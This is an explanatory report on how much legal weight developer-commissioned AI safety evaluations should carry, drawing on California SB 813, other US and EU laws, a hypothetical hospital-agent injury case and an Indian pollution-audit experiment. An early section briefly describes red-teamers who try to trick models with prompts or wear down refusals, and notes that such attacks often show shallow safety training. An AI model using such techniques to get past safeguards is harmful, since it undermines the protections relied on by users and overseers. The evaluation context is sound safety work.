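# Should safety evaluations commissioned by AI developers be conclusive or open to challenge?

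## What is a commissioned safety evaluation, and what would make it conclusive?

A commissioned safety evaluation is a safety test or audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that the system's developer orders and pays for, alone or with others, and that an outside firm or institute (the evaluator) carries out. The report is the evaluator's written finding, and it is favourable if the evaluator concludes that the system meets the stated standard. Developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have brought in outside testers before major releases since about 2023, and by 2026 insurers, large customers and lawmakers had taken an interest in the results.

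That interest raises the legal question of how much a favourable report should count if it is later disputed by a regulator who doubts that the system should stay on sale, or by a person the system has injured. In law, a finding is conclusive when it settles the question and the judge or official hears no evidence against it. Most written findings have far less force, and the law has several degrees in between.

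### What outside evaluators do

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms. Evaluation is any work that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and means checking whether one particular claim is true, such as a developer's statement of how much computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically examines a company's records, technology and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. A commissioned evaluation can be a test, an audit or a mixture of the two.

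Capability tests measure what a system can do, especially whether it could help someone do serious damage. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester gives the model a deliberately vulnerable network and sees whether it can break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Many tests run automatically, often with a second language model marking the answers, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that older tests mostly treated models as chatbots and asked them questions. An agent, an AI system that acts on its own through other software, needs a simulated workplace instead, which can be set up incorrectly. For example, OpenAI has disclosed that a faulty set-up in capture-the-flag tests run by Irregular,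 one of its outside security testers, gave models access to the public internet, although Irregular had meant the tests to run in isolation.

Other evaluators attack the safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. They try to trick the model with prompts or wear down its refusals over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says such attacks often show that safety training is shallow and that the harmful abilities are still accessible. It adds that the outcome depends heavily on the tester's skill, so a failed attack by a mediocre tester proves little.

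Audits of company practice are much rarer. The auditor looks at how the company guards its models against theft, who can stop a release and whether staff follow the written safety policy. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most outside work still focused on the models, with little on the organisations. Most evaluators also had no better access than an ordinary user.

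Developers hire outsiders for several kinds of work, and not all of it is a check. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming the developer's own results, testing the same safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. A biologist who helps design the developer's tests is supplying expertise and has checked nothing. Confirmation itself varies widely, since an evaluator who repeats the developer's tests can catch a coding error, while one who reviews only their design cannot. A judge who learns only that "an outside firm was involved" therefore knows very little about what was checked.

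### Who orders the work, and why a regulator would want it

The developer usually chooses the evaluator. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked on pre-release testing of its o3 model with the British and American government institutes for AI safety and with private labs, including METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. A private lab's test is a commissioned evaluation if the developer pays for it, but a government institute's test is not, because the institute works for the state.

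According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency that summarised OpenAI's policy, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing time and never ties payment to the result. Philanthropists have covered part of the cost elsewhere, though Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, describes their support as unpredictable and insufficient. Individually negotiated and mostly confidential contracts set the remaining terms. Brundage and colleagues write that when an evaluator needs non-public information, the developer can substantially influence when the work happens, what it covers and what the public can read.

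A regulator might rely on work done under such terms mainly because the alternatives are worse or scarce. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". More openness would help only in part, since many of the important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Governments could do all the testing, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most of them could hire enough specialists or keep pace with new models. They propose that private firms carry out the audits while public authorities accredit the firms, set minimum standards and punish negligent work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which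 brings together nine countries and the European Union, also calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The level of detail in the reports matters a great deal to officials. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to disclose enough for a reader to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, to repeat it.

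The case for private auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* deserves somewhat less weight because several of the more than forty people who signed the paper work for evaluators that would gain from a larger market. Its best evidence of benefit comes from British and American government institutes, whose tests before release found problems that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing finds faults, but weaker evidence that an evaluator paid by the developer would report them as freely.

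Developers may also commission evaluations to prepare for lawsuits. Nobody yet knows what a court will regard as reasonable care in releasing an advanced AI system, and Brundage and colleagues expect a credible audit to let a company document its care in advance instead of having to argue for it after an accident. Developers have not publicly claimed that such reports should be conclusive. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them.

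### A developer, a hospital and a stranger

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells hospitals an AI agent that renews prescriptions. The agent reads the patient's record, checks the doctor's standing instructions and sends the order to a pharmacy without a person approving it. One hospital will buy the agent only if somebody outside the company has tested it. The developer's insurer also wants an outside test, because it has no accident history on which to base a premium. The developer, hospital and insurer jointly select a firm as the evaluator, and the developer pays the firm's fee.

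They also agree on the standard. The agent must stop and ask a person in at least 995 of every 1,000 cases where it cannot be sure whose record it has open. The evaluator builds a simulated hospital and gives the agent 1,000 renewals with misspelt names or missing birth dates. The agent stops in 998 of them, and the evaluator reports that the agent meets the standard.

Eight months later the agent encounters a situation the evaluator had not considered. The records the hospital shares with neighbouring clinics include two women called Ruth Allen with the same date of birth. One is the hospital's patient and takes a blood thinner. The other has never been to the hospital. The agent sends the renewal to the wrong woman's pharmacy, she assumes her doctor has changed her tablets, and two weeks later she is in intensive care with internal bleeding. She sues the developer. Her lawyer obtains the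 hospital's logs, which show that in the month before the accident the agent came across identical names and birth dates 14 times and stopped only three times.

Suppose the law requires a developer to compensate anyone its agent injures unless the developer proves that the agent met the standard, so the only fact in dispute is whether it did. The developer submits the report as evidence, and Allen submits the logs. How the court proceeds depends on the report's legal weight.

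### The two burdens of proof

For any disputed fact, a party to a lawsuit may carry two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the fact true. A party that fails to do so loses the point before the jury considers it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, which in most civil cases means showing that the fact is more likely true than not. It matters most when the evidence on both sides weighs the same, because the party with the burden then loses. Normally one party starts with both burdens. The California Evidence Code's *Chapter 2. Burden Of Producing Evidence* (2007) requires whoever has the burden of proof on a fact to bring the first evidence of it.

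A presumption is a rule that makes the court infer one fact from another. In the textbook example, once a sender proves that he mailed a correctly addressed letter, the court presumes that it arrived. The kind of presumption determines what the addressee must do in response. In American federal courts, the default for civil cases is Federal Rule of Evidence 301, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*. The party opposing the presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it at the start. So the addressee may testify that no letter came, and the sender must then convince the court that one did. Congress can set a different rule in a particular statute.

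The other side can remove such a presumption just by producing contrary evidence, as the US Supreme Court held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Melvin Hicks claimed that his employer had dismissed him because of his race, and he proved enough to raise a presumption of discrimination. The employer answered with evidence that he had repeatedly broken its rules. The Court held that the presumption then "drops from the case", so Hicks had to persuade the trial judge of discrimination without it. The judge had disbelieved the employer's explanation, but that made no difference because the employer only had to produce evidence.

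### Six weights for one report

A report has the least weight when it is inadmissible and the court does not look at it. A judge might exclude it because nobody from the evaluator is in court to answer questions about how the tests ran. The developer then has to prove by other means that its agent met the standard, for instance by calling its own engineers or the evaluator's testers as witnesses. Exclusion can also hurt injured people. If the evaluator had found that the agent fell short of the standard, a rule against all such reports would have kept that finding from Allen's jury.

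As relevant evidence, the report goes to the jury with the hospital's logs, and the jury gives each the credit it seems to deserve. The report shifts neither burden. Jurors may decide that 998 good results on misspelt names are weak evidence about identical names. If they cannot decide either way, Allen wins, because the developer had to persuade them. California's legislature chose this weight for certain AI audits in 2026. *SB 813* (2026), as reproduced by GovBuddy, makes them "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

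A presumption modelled on Rule 301 helps the developer more, but only against an opponent who has no evidence. The favourable report now means that Allen must produce evidence that the agent fell short. If she had never obtained the logs, the judge would have to accept that the agent met the standard, and her claim would fail. Because she has the logs, she can meet this requirement, so the presumption disappears and the developer must again persuade the jury. The report stays in evidence for the jury to weigh. California has the same kind of presumption in section 604 of its Evidence Code, which was still in force in July 2026. In practice, such a presumption filters out claims that have no evidence behind them.

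If the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, Allen must prove that the agent did not meet the standard, and a tie goes to the developer. In principle this affects only close cases, but the burden on Allen is greater than that suggests, because the developer and the hospital hold most of the evidence she would need: the logs, the successive versions of the software and the evaluator's contract. The California Evidence Code's *Section 600-607* (2009) contains both kinds of presumption. It uses the kind that shifts the burden of proof to carry out a public policy, such as protecting the validity of marriages or the stability of titles to property, and the kind that affects only the production of evidence merely to help decide the case at hand. A legislature that wanted to reward developers for submitting to evaluation would be pursuing a public policy.

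Both presumptions make a difference in Allen's case because the hypothetical law places the burdens on the developer. In an ordinary American negligence suit, the injured person carries both burdens from the start and has to prove that the defendant was careless. If the law presumed there that the developer took reasonable care, Allen would have to do roughly what she has to do anyway. The presumption could still change the result if the statute demanded stronger proof than usual, or if jurors saw the presumption as official approval. Whether such a law favors developers therefore depends a good deal on who carried the burdens before it.

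Under a complete defence with exceptions, the developer wins if it holds a valid favourable report from a qualified evaluator, even if the agent did not meet the standard. Allen's logs matter only if they help her prove an exception listed in the statute, such as that the developer altered the agent after the test or concealed known failures from the evaluator. Safe harbours, rules that protect a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions, often work this way.

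At the top of the scale, the finding is conclusive. The court takes it as true that the agent met the standard and refuses to hear about the 11 failures. In its pure form, the rule applies even if the developer deceived the evaluator. Lawyers have long pointed out that a rule like this has little to do with evidence. *Presumptions*, a chapter on California practice, classes conclusive presumptions as rules of substantive law, citing, among other authorities, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989). The California rule in that case treated a married woman's husband as the father of her child in most circumstances, whatever a blood test might show, because the state had decided that biology should not matter. Likewise, a legislature that makes favourable reports conclusive would be deciding that the agent's actual safety does not matter for the purposes of the lawsuit.

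A conclusive finding settles only what the evaluator found. If the law makes it conclusive that the agent met the standard on the day of the test, Allen can still argue that the agent had changed by the day of her injury. If the law allows claims for carelessness, she can also argue that a careful developer would have tested identical names whatever the standard required. The wording of the finding can therefore matter as much as whether it is conclusive, since she might do better under this narrow rule than under one that gives the developer a complete defence.

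### Conclusive for whom?

A report can have different weight for the regulator, for the parties who chose the evaluator, and for outsiders, meaning people like Allen whom the system affects and who had no part in the choice. People who debate the weight of evaluations often speak as if it were the same for everybody.

A regulator can rely on a favourable report without being bound by it. It may skip an inspection because of the report, then change its mind a week later. A statute that made the report conclusive on the regulator would stop it from using its own judgement. If its staff reran the evaluator's tests with identical names and watched the AI agent fail, they would have to leave it on sale until the report expired or the legislature intervened.

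The developer, the insurer and the hospital, by contrast, can bind themselves by agreement. Their contract might require the insurer to issue the policy and the hospital to accept the software if the report is favourable, and bar all three from reopening the finding. Californian law already holds people to some written statements in this way. Under the California Evidence Code's *Section 620-624* (2009), the facts recited in a written instrument are conclusively presumed true between the parties to it, except for any statement of the price paid. In *Plaza Freeway Ltd. Partnership v. First Mountain Bank* (2000), a bank had signed an estoppel certificate, in which a tenant confirms the terms of its lease, and the California Court of Appeal did not let the bank contradict the material terms afterwards. The parties do not write an evaluator's report themselves, however, so their contract would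 have to state that they accept its findings as final.

The hospital promised the developer and the insurer that it would treat the report as final, but Allen signed nothing, so that promise gives the developer no defense against her claim. The report can count against her only under a statute or a rule that the courts apply to everyone. The regulator's position doesn't decide her claim either. An agency could accept the report and keep the agent on the market while a jury, hearing the report as one piece of evidence, orders the developer to pay for her injuries.

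## What weight do AI laws give these reports now?

A statute could make a favourable report count against Ruth Allen even though she signed nothing. California considered three weights for such reports between March 2025 and September 2026 and enacted the weakest. Connecticut allows verification as evidence in private lawsuits over injury and property damage, but not in the state's own enforcement cases. The European Union presumes that a system built to certain official standards complies with the law, but the authorities can show otherwise. None of these laws makes a favourable report conclusive against an injured person.

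### How California's shield became one piece of evidence

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 on 21 February 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, as a bill to make occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven. On 26 March he replaced the entire text with a scheme for certifying AI. CalMatters' Digital Democracy, a database of California legislation, holds every version since then, and these show when each provision on legal weight was added and removed.

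Under the March text, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. These were the forerunners of today's independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that a government approves to assess AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, the certificate would have given the defendant a complete defence, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Allen's logs would have been nearly useless to her, because 11 failures in a month suggest carelessness but don't show that anyone meant to hurt her.

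The hospital would have had the same protection as the developer. The staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), noted that the defence covered everyone who used a certified system, and it called the bill an "immunity shield". In its example, a company buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on public streets anyway. If one of them kills a pedestrian, the family can recover nothing from the company or the developer. Such a company would do better not to look for problems, since looking could only produce evidence that it had acted on purpose. The bill did give developers some reason to keep up their standards, though the analysis gave this little credit. The defence required a valid certificate at the time of the injury, and the certifier had to withdraw certificates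 from systems that fell short.

Consumer groups opposed the defence itself. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a developer with a good certificate could always use it to argue that it had taken due care. Under the defence, however, injured people would lose their claims because of a certifier's poor standards. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute also objected that the developer would have kept its defence even while the Attorney General was removing the certifier's designation or the certifier was starting to withdraw the certificate.

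Business groups also opposed the bill, but for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies and feared that industry would have too little say. The passages the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes from their letters contain no complaint about the defence. The bill's supporters were 21 individuals and Fathom, the organisation that sponsored it. Fathom hoped to become a certifier and told the committee that only a handful of bodies, itself included, had the necessary expertise.

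McNerney agreed to give up the complete defence, and the committee passed the amended bill by ten votes to none on 29 April 2025. The 1 May text contained a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care if the system held a certificate at the time of the injury. The presumption applied only to suits against developers, so the hospital lost its protection.

How much this presumption would have helped a developer is unclear. An injured person could have overcome it by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That sounds like the weaker of California's two kinds of presumption, which would have changed almost nothing in an ordinary negligence suit. But the bill's findings declared that reducing the risk of litigation encourages investment. A developer could have cited this public policy to argue for the stronger kind, which shifts the burden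 of persuasion, and the courts would have had to decide which kind applied.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis of this version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), still described the bill as a shield against liability. It also warned that the presumption might encourage people to sue who otherwise would not, at a cost of about $10,500 in staff time for each eight-hour court day. It did not explain why a rule that favours defendants would attract more plaintiffs.

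The bill's new text of 5 January 2026 dropped the presumption. It set up a state commission to designate IVOs and set stricter requirements for them. An applicant had to define the level of risk it considered acceptable, choose measurable targets and keep monitoring a system after certifying it. The text did not address how much weight a certificate would carry in court. The Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis that month omits the presumption from its list of provisions but repeats the 2025 estimate of what the presumption would cost the courts, so someone who reads only the estimate would think the presumption was still in the bill. TechNet now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had joined the opponents. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill 31 to 7.

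The commission's task changed again in June. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's 16 June text, which required the commission to write minimum standards for testing whether a system met California law and advanced standards for testing whether it went well beyond that. The Chamber of Commerce asked whether these would be advisory guidance or would become regulatory benchmarks in practice. The provisions the committee lists do not settle this for the courts. The clause that made audits relevant but not conclusive was added between 16 June and 24 August, while the commission was still in the bill.

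Amendments on 24 August then removed the commission and the state-made standards, and made clear that no developer has to hire an IVO. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the amendments. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The vote is weak evidence that the milder clause on audits won over the opponents, since several other provisions they disliked had also been removed.

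### What the enacted clause covers

Section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code applies to any action alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of an AI system caused harm. It makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant if the audit followed a standard identified under the new law. The audit's result does not affect its relevance, so a developer can tell the jury about a favourable report and Allen can tell it about an unfavourable one.

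The clause changes fairly little, because California judges may generally admit relevant evidence without it. It mainly prevents the developer from claiming that the audit settles the case and Allen from claiming that the audit is irrelevant. If nobody from the evaluator testifies, she can still object that the report's contents are hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert.

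It is less clear which audits qualify. Before the August amendments, the clause covered an audit "performed on the system or model" under a standard the commission had published. The amendments deleted the quoted words and changed "published" to "identified", although by then the state no longer planned to write any standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency, which took over the commission's role, must set criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028 and consider existing standards when it does. Until then, a developer will find it hard to show that its audit followed a standard identified under the law. Its report would still be admissible, subject to the usual objections.

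A second late change altered the definition of a "covered AI audit". The text of 24 August defined it as an assessment of whether a system meets the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final text defines it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The weight clause refers simply to "an audit", so it may cover audits outside this definition. But if a court reads the two together, the clause would cover a review of the developer's paperwork and might not cover the simulated hospital test in Allen's case.

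Other provisions limit how much an audit can help or hurt a developer. Nobody is liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the law, but the word "solely" leaves room to use such a failure alongside other proof of carelessness. The agency must also say on its website that publishing its criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system. That statement could help Allen's lawyer if the developer hints to the jury that California has approved its product.

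The law also lets developers decide whether to commission an audit. In its July 2026 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite repeated attempts. Earlier drafts of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, required an annual audit, with the results going to the Attorney General, and an early draft of a law on companion chatbots required regular audits. Both requirements were removed before the bills became law. Two other chatbot bills, still pending in July, would have allowed the Attorney General to pass information from compulsory audits to public prosecutors.

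### California's rules on payment and independence

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The IVO must also be independent of that party in its operations and management, and free of the party's control when it reaches conclusions. The agency must consider these rules, among other criteria, before it designates an IVO. They do not apply to every firm that tests AI systems in California.

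The final amendments, made between 24 and 30 August, loosened the rule on financial independence. The 24 August text defined an IVO as an auditor without any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer would have had trouble meeting that definition. The final text dropped the word "financial" and added permission to accept market-rate fees. The agency must still consider whether the evaluator keeps its financial relationships from affecting its judgement, but officials have more discretion.

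The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consider conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations, poor documentation, failures to follow appropriate standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The 2025 versions would also have let the Attorney General revoke a designation when a certified system caused significant harm. The enacted list has no equivalent, so an accident like Allen's would not by itself put the evaluator's designation at risk. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature any funding changes that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

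AB 1405, a separate bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with the auditors. The 2025 version would have enrolled AI auditors with the Government Operations Agency, listed them in a central repository and let people report their misconduct. Only enrolled auditors could have carried out audits required by state law or regulation. In 2026 she and McNerney announced that the two bills would work together, with hers providing the registry. For a time SB 813 was to take effect only if AB 1405 did, but the enacted version does not include that condition. On 1 July 2026 AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

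The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405 because AI auditing was not an established profession. They called the field "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, along with clear standards that would let the public and the courts rely on their reports. Their criticism is a strong reason not to give audit reports special weight yet, though they were opposing a bill meant to organise the field.

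Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 sets a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations, so they were not yet due in early October. An order of this kind directs state agencies, and only the legislature or the courts could turn the recommendations into a rule about how much an audit proves in a lawsuit.

### Connecticut separates private suits from state enforcement

Under Connecticut's pilot programme, by contrast, a verification is admissible only in private suits over personal injury or property damage, and the law makes three exceptions even there. When the state brings an enforcement case, the verification is inadmissible and cannot create any presumption. These rules are in section 47 of Public Act 26-100, which replaced section 33 of Public Act 26-15.

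Allen's suit is a private injury case, so in Connecticut her jury could hear about the verification unless one of the exceptions applied. If the state sued the same developer over the same agent, the developer would have to defend itself with other proof. The pilot therefore protects the state's judgement more firmly than Allen's position. California's clause, by contrast, covers any action alleging that an AI system caused harm, which could include a public prosecutor's case.

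### Illinois and Congress require audits without settling their weight

Illinois lawmakers took up the outside audit requirement that California repeatedly dropped. They passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026 and sent it to Governor JB Pritzker, who had signalled by 1 July that he intended to sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill. It covers developers of large foundation models with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An outside auditor must check every year whether they comply.

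The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. Its report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the public gets a high-level summary.

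The account of SB 315 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no provision on how much weight such a report carries in court. Without one, the ordinary rules of evidence would apply, and a report might well help the state more than the developer. The Attorney General would receive a signed description of every material deviation, prepared by people with full access to the company. The report would be much less useful in a case like Allen's, because it would examine the developer's plan for catastrophic risks and probably not how its software tells two patients apart.

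In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a similar federal law, the Great American AI Act. Under it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and write their conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance with the Act and the adequacy of their risk controls. The center would review the results and could refer matters to the Attorney General, and it could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence. As in Illinois, the government would use the reports mainly to find violations. Neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill, has any force in court unless Congress enacts it.

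### The European Union presumes conformity with standards

The EU's AI Act gives its strongest presumption to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system or model that conforms to the standard is presumed under Article 40 to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the standard covers record-keeping but not accuracy, the presumption extends only to record-keeping.

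For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer checks its own system and declares that it conforms, with no outside evaluator. Some other systems, including certain biometric systems and AI built into products that already required outside assessment, need a certificate from a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has designated. The developer usually chooses the notified body and pays it. Even then, the presumption in Article 40 comes from conforming to the standard, and the certificate is proof that somebody has checked.

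The Act does attach a presumption to a certificate in one area, cybersecurity. Under Article 42, a high-risk system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. This is the closest EU counterpart to the certificate in the May 2025 version of SB 813, but it is much narrower. It is limited to cybersecurity schemes adopted by the EU and concerns compliance with the Act, while the Californian certificate would have supported a presumption of reasonable care in a lawsuit over an injury.

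If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system, whatever standards the developer followed. Under Article 82, if the authority finds that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even though it complies fully with the Act, it must require the company to remove the risk. If a European authority had seen Allen's logs, neither the standard nor the certificate would have prevented it from ordering a correction.

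Developers of general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can also sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Act lets them rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Code's opening provisions say that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory can therefore point to its adherence when the Commission asks how it meets its obligations, but only following a harmonised standard would give it a presumption of compliance.

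The Code's safety chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the most powerful models. A signatory may do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already passed the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

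### European injury claims presume in the other direction

Compliance with the AI Act does not decide whether an injured person receives compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

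The directive contains several presumptions that help the injured person, all of which the manufacturer may rebut. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, or if the injured person shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. In technically complex cases, where proof would be excessively difficult even after evidence is disclosed, the injured person need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

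If Allen's accident happened in a member state and the agent went on sale there in 2027, the court would first decide whether her claim was plausible enough to order disclosure. The developer would then have to produce its records, including the evaluator's working papers if the court found them necessary and proportionate. If the technical difficulty remained excessive, Allen could use the hospital's logs to show that a defect was likely. The developer could cite the favourable report in rebuttal, and the court could give it as much credit as it deserved, but the directive would not require the court to presume that the agent was safe. Following a voluntary standard would not be a defence either. The directive excuses a manufacturer if complying with a legal requirement made its product defective, but a developer can normally meet the AI Act's requirements without using the harmonised standard.

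Article 40 could still affect such a case indirectly. Suppose Allen tried to prove a defect by showing that the agent broke the AI Act's rules on accuracy. The developer would answer that it had followed the harmonised standard and was therefore presumed to comply. National courts will have to decide how far a presumption written for market regulation applies to compensation claims. Even if the developer won this point, Allen could still use the other routes to proving a defect.

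### The laws on the scale of weights

| Law or proposal | Status | What the report or certificate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, text of 26 March 2025 | Replaced | Complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, text of 1 May 2025 | Replaced | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| California SB 813, text of 5 January 2026 | Replaced | No provision on weight |
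| California SB 813, section 8898.4(b) | Signed 9 September 2026 | Relevant evidence, not conclusive |
| Connecticut pilot, Public Act 26-100, section 47 | Enacted | Admissible in private injury and property suits, with three exceptions; inadmissible in state enforcement, with no presumption |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature; awaiting signature on 1 July 2026 | No weight provision in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account; ordinary rules of evidence would then apply |
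| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audit results go to a federal center, which can refer matters for enforcement |
| EU AI Act, Article 40 | Enacted | Rebuttable presumption of conformity for systems that meet a harmonised standard; an outside report serves as proof that they do |
| EU AI Act, Article 42 | Enacted | Presumption from a cybersecurity certificate, for cybersecurity requirements only |
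| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | A way to demonstrate compliance, not conclusive |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Evidence the manufacturer can use in rebuttal; the presumptions favour the injured person |

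## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

California's SB 813 bars fees that depend on the result of an audit, but it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Ruth Allen's jury would have to decide how far to trust a report produced under that arrangement. Evidence from pollution control and bond ratings suggests that auditors tend to favour the firms that hire them, even when nobody pays for a particular result. Changing who pays may not be enough to fix this. The reform with the best results also took away the firm's choice of auditor and sent a second team to re-check the pollution readings.

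### How a developer can get a kinder report without buying one

If the evaluator in Allen's case had thought to test identical names, the agent would probably have failed, judging by the hospital's logs. But the developer plans a new version within the year and will need another report. An evaluator that fails the agent in spring may not be hired again in autumn, and a fixed fee for the spring test does not remove that risk.

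The developer can also compare evaluators before hiring one. It might ask three firms how they would test the agent, then hire the one that proposes testing it only on misspelt names and missing birth dates. Even if all three firms are honest, the more lenient ones will get more of the work as long as the developer chooses. The reports that reach a court will then be more favourable than the average evaluator's opinion.

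The developer also benefits from controlling access and publication. If the contract requires the developer's consent to publish, the developer can commission two evaluations and show the court only the more favorable one. Allen's lawyer could demand the other during the lawsuit, but would have to think to ask for it.

Evaluators that charge nothing still have a reason to be lenient. They can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, so a harsh report may lose them access to the next one. For an institute that built its reputation on seeing new systems early, that could matter more than a fee.

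A ban on result-dependent fees removes the crudest incentive, paying the evaluator more for a pass. But evaluators can still hope for repeat business and fear losing future access, and developers can still shop for an evaluator and control access and publication.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these pressures comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and files a report with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Despite these strict rules, the board believed that the reports were unreliable and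 barely reviewed them. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the board to test new audit rules. It covered the 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to hire private auditors. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

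Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the one it drew. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

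Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning that anyone might re-check them. Those auditors had reported airborne dust within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The colleges found dust over the limit at 59% of plants and in that narrow band at only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

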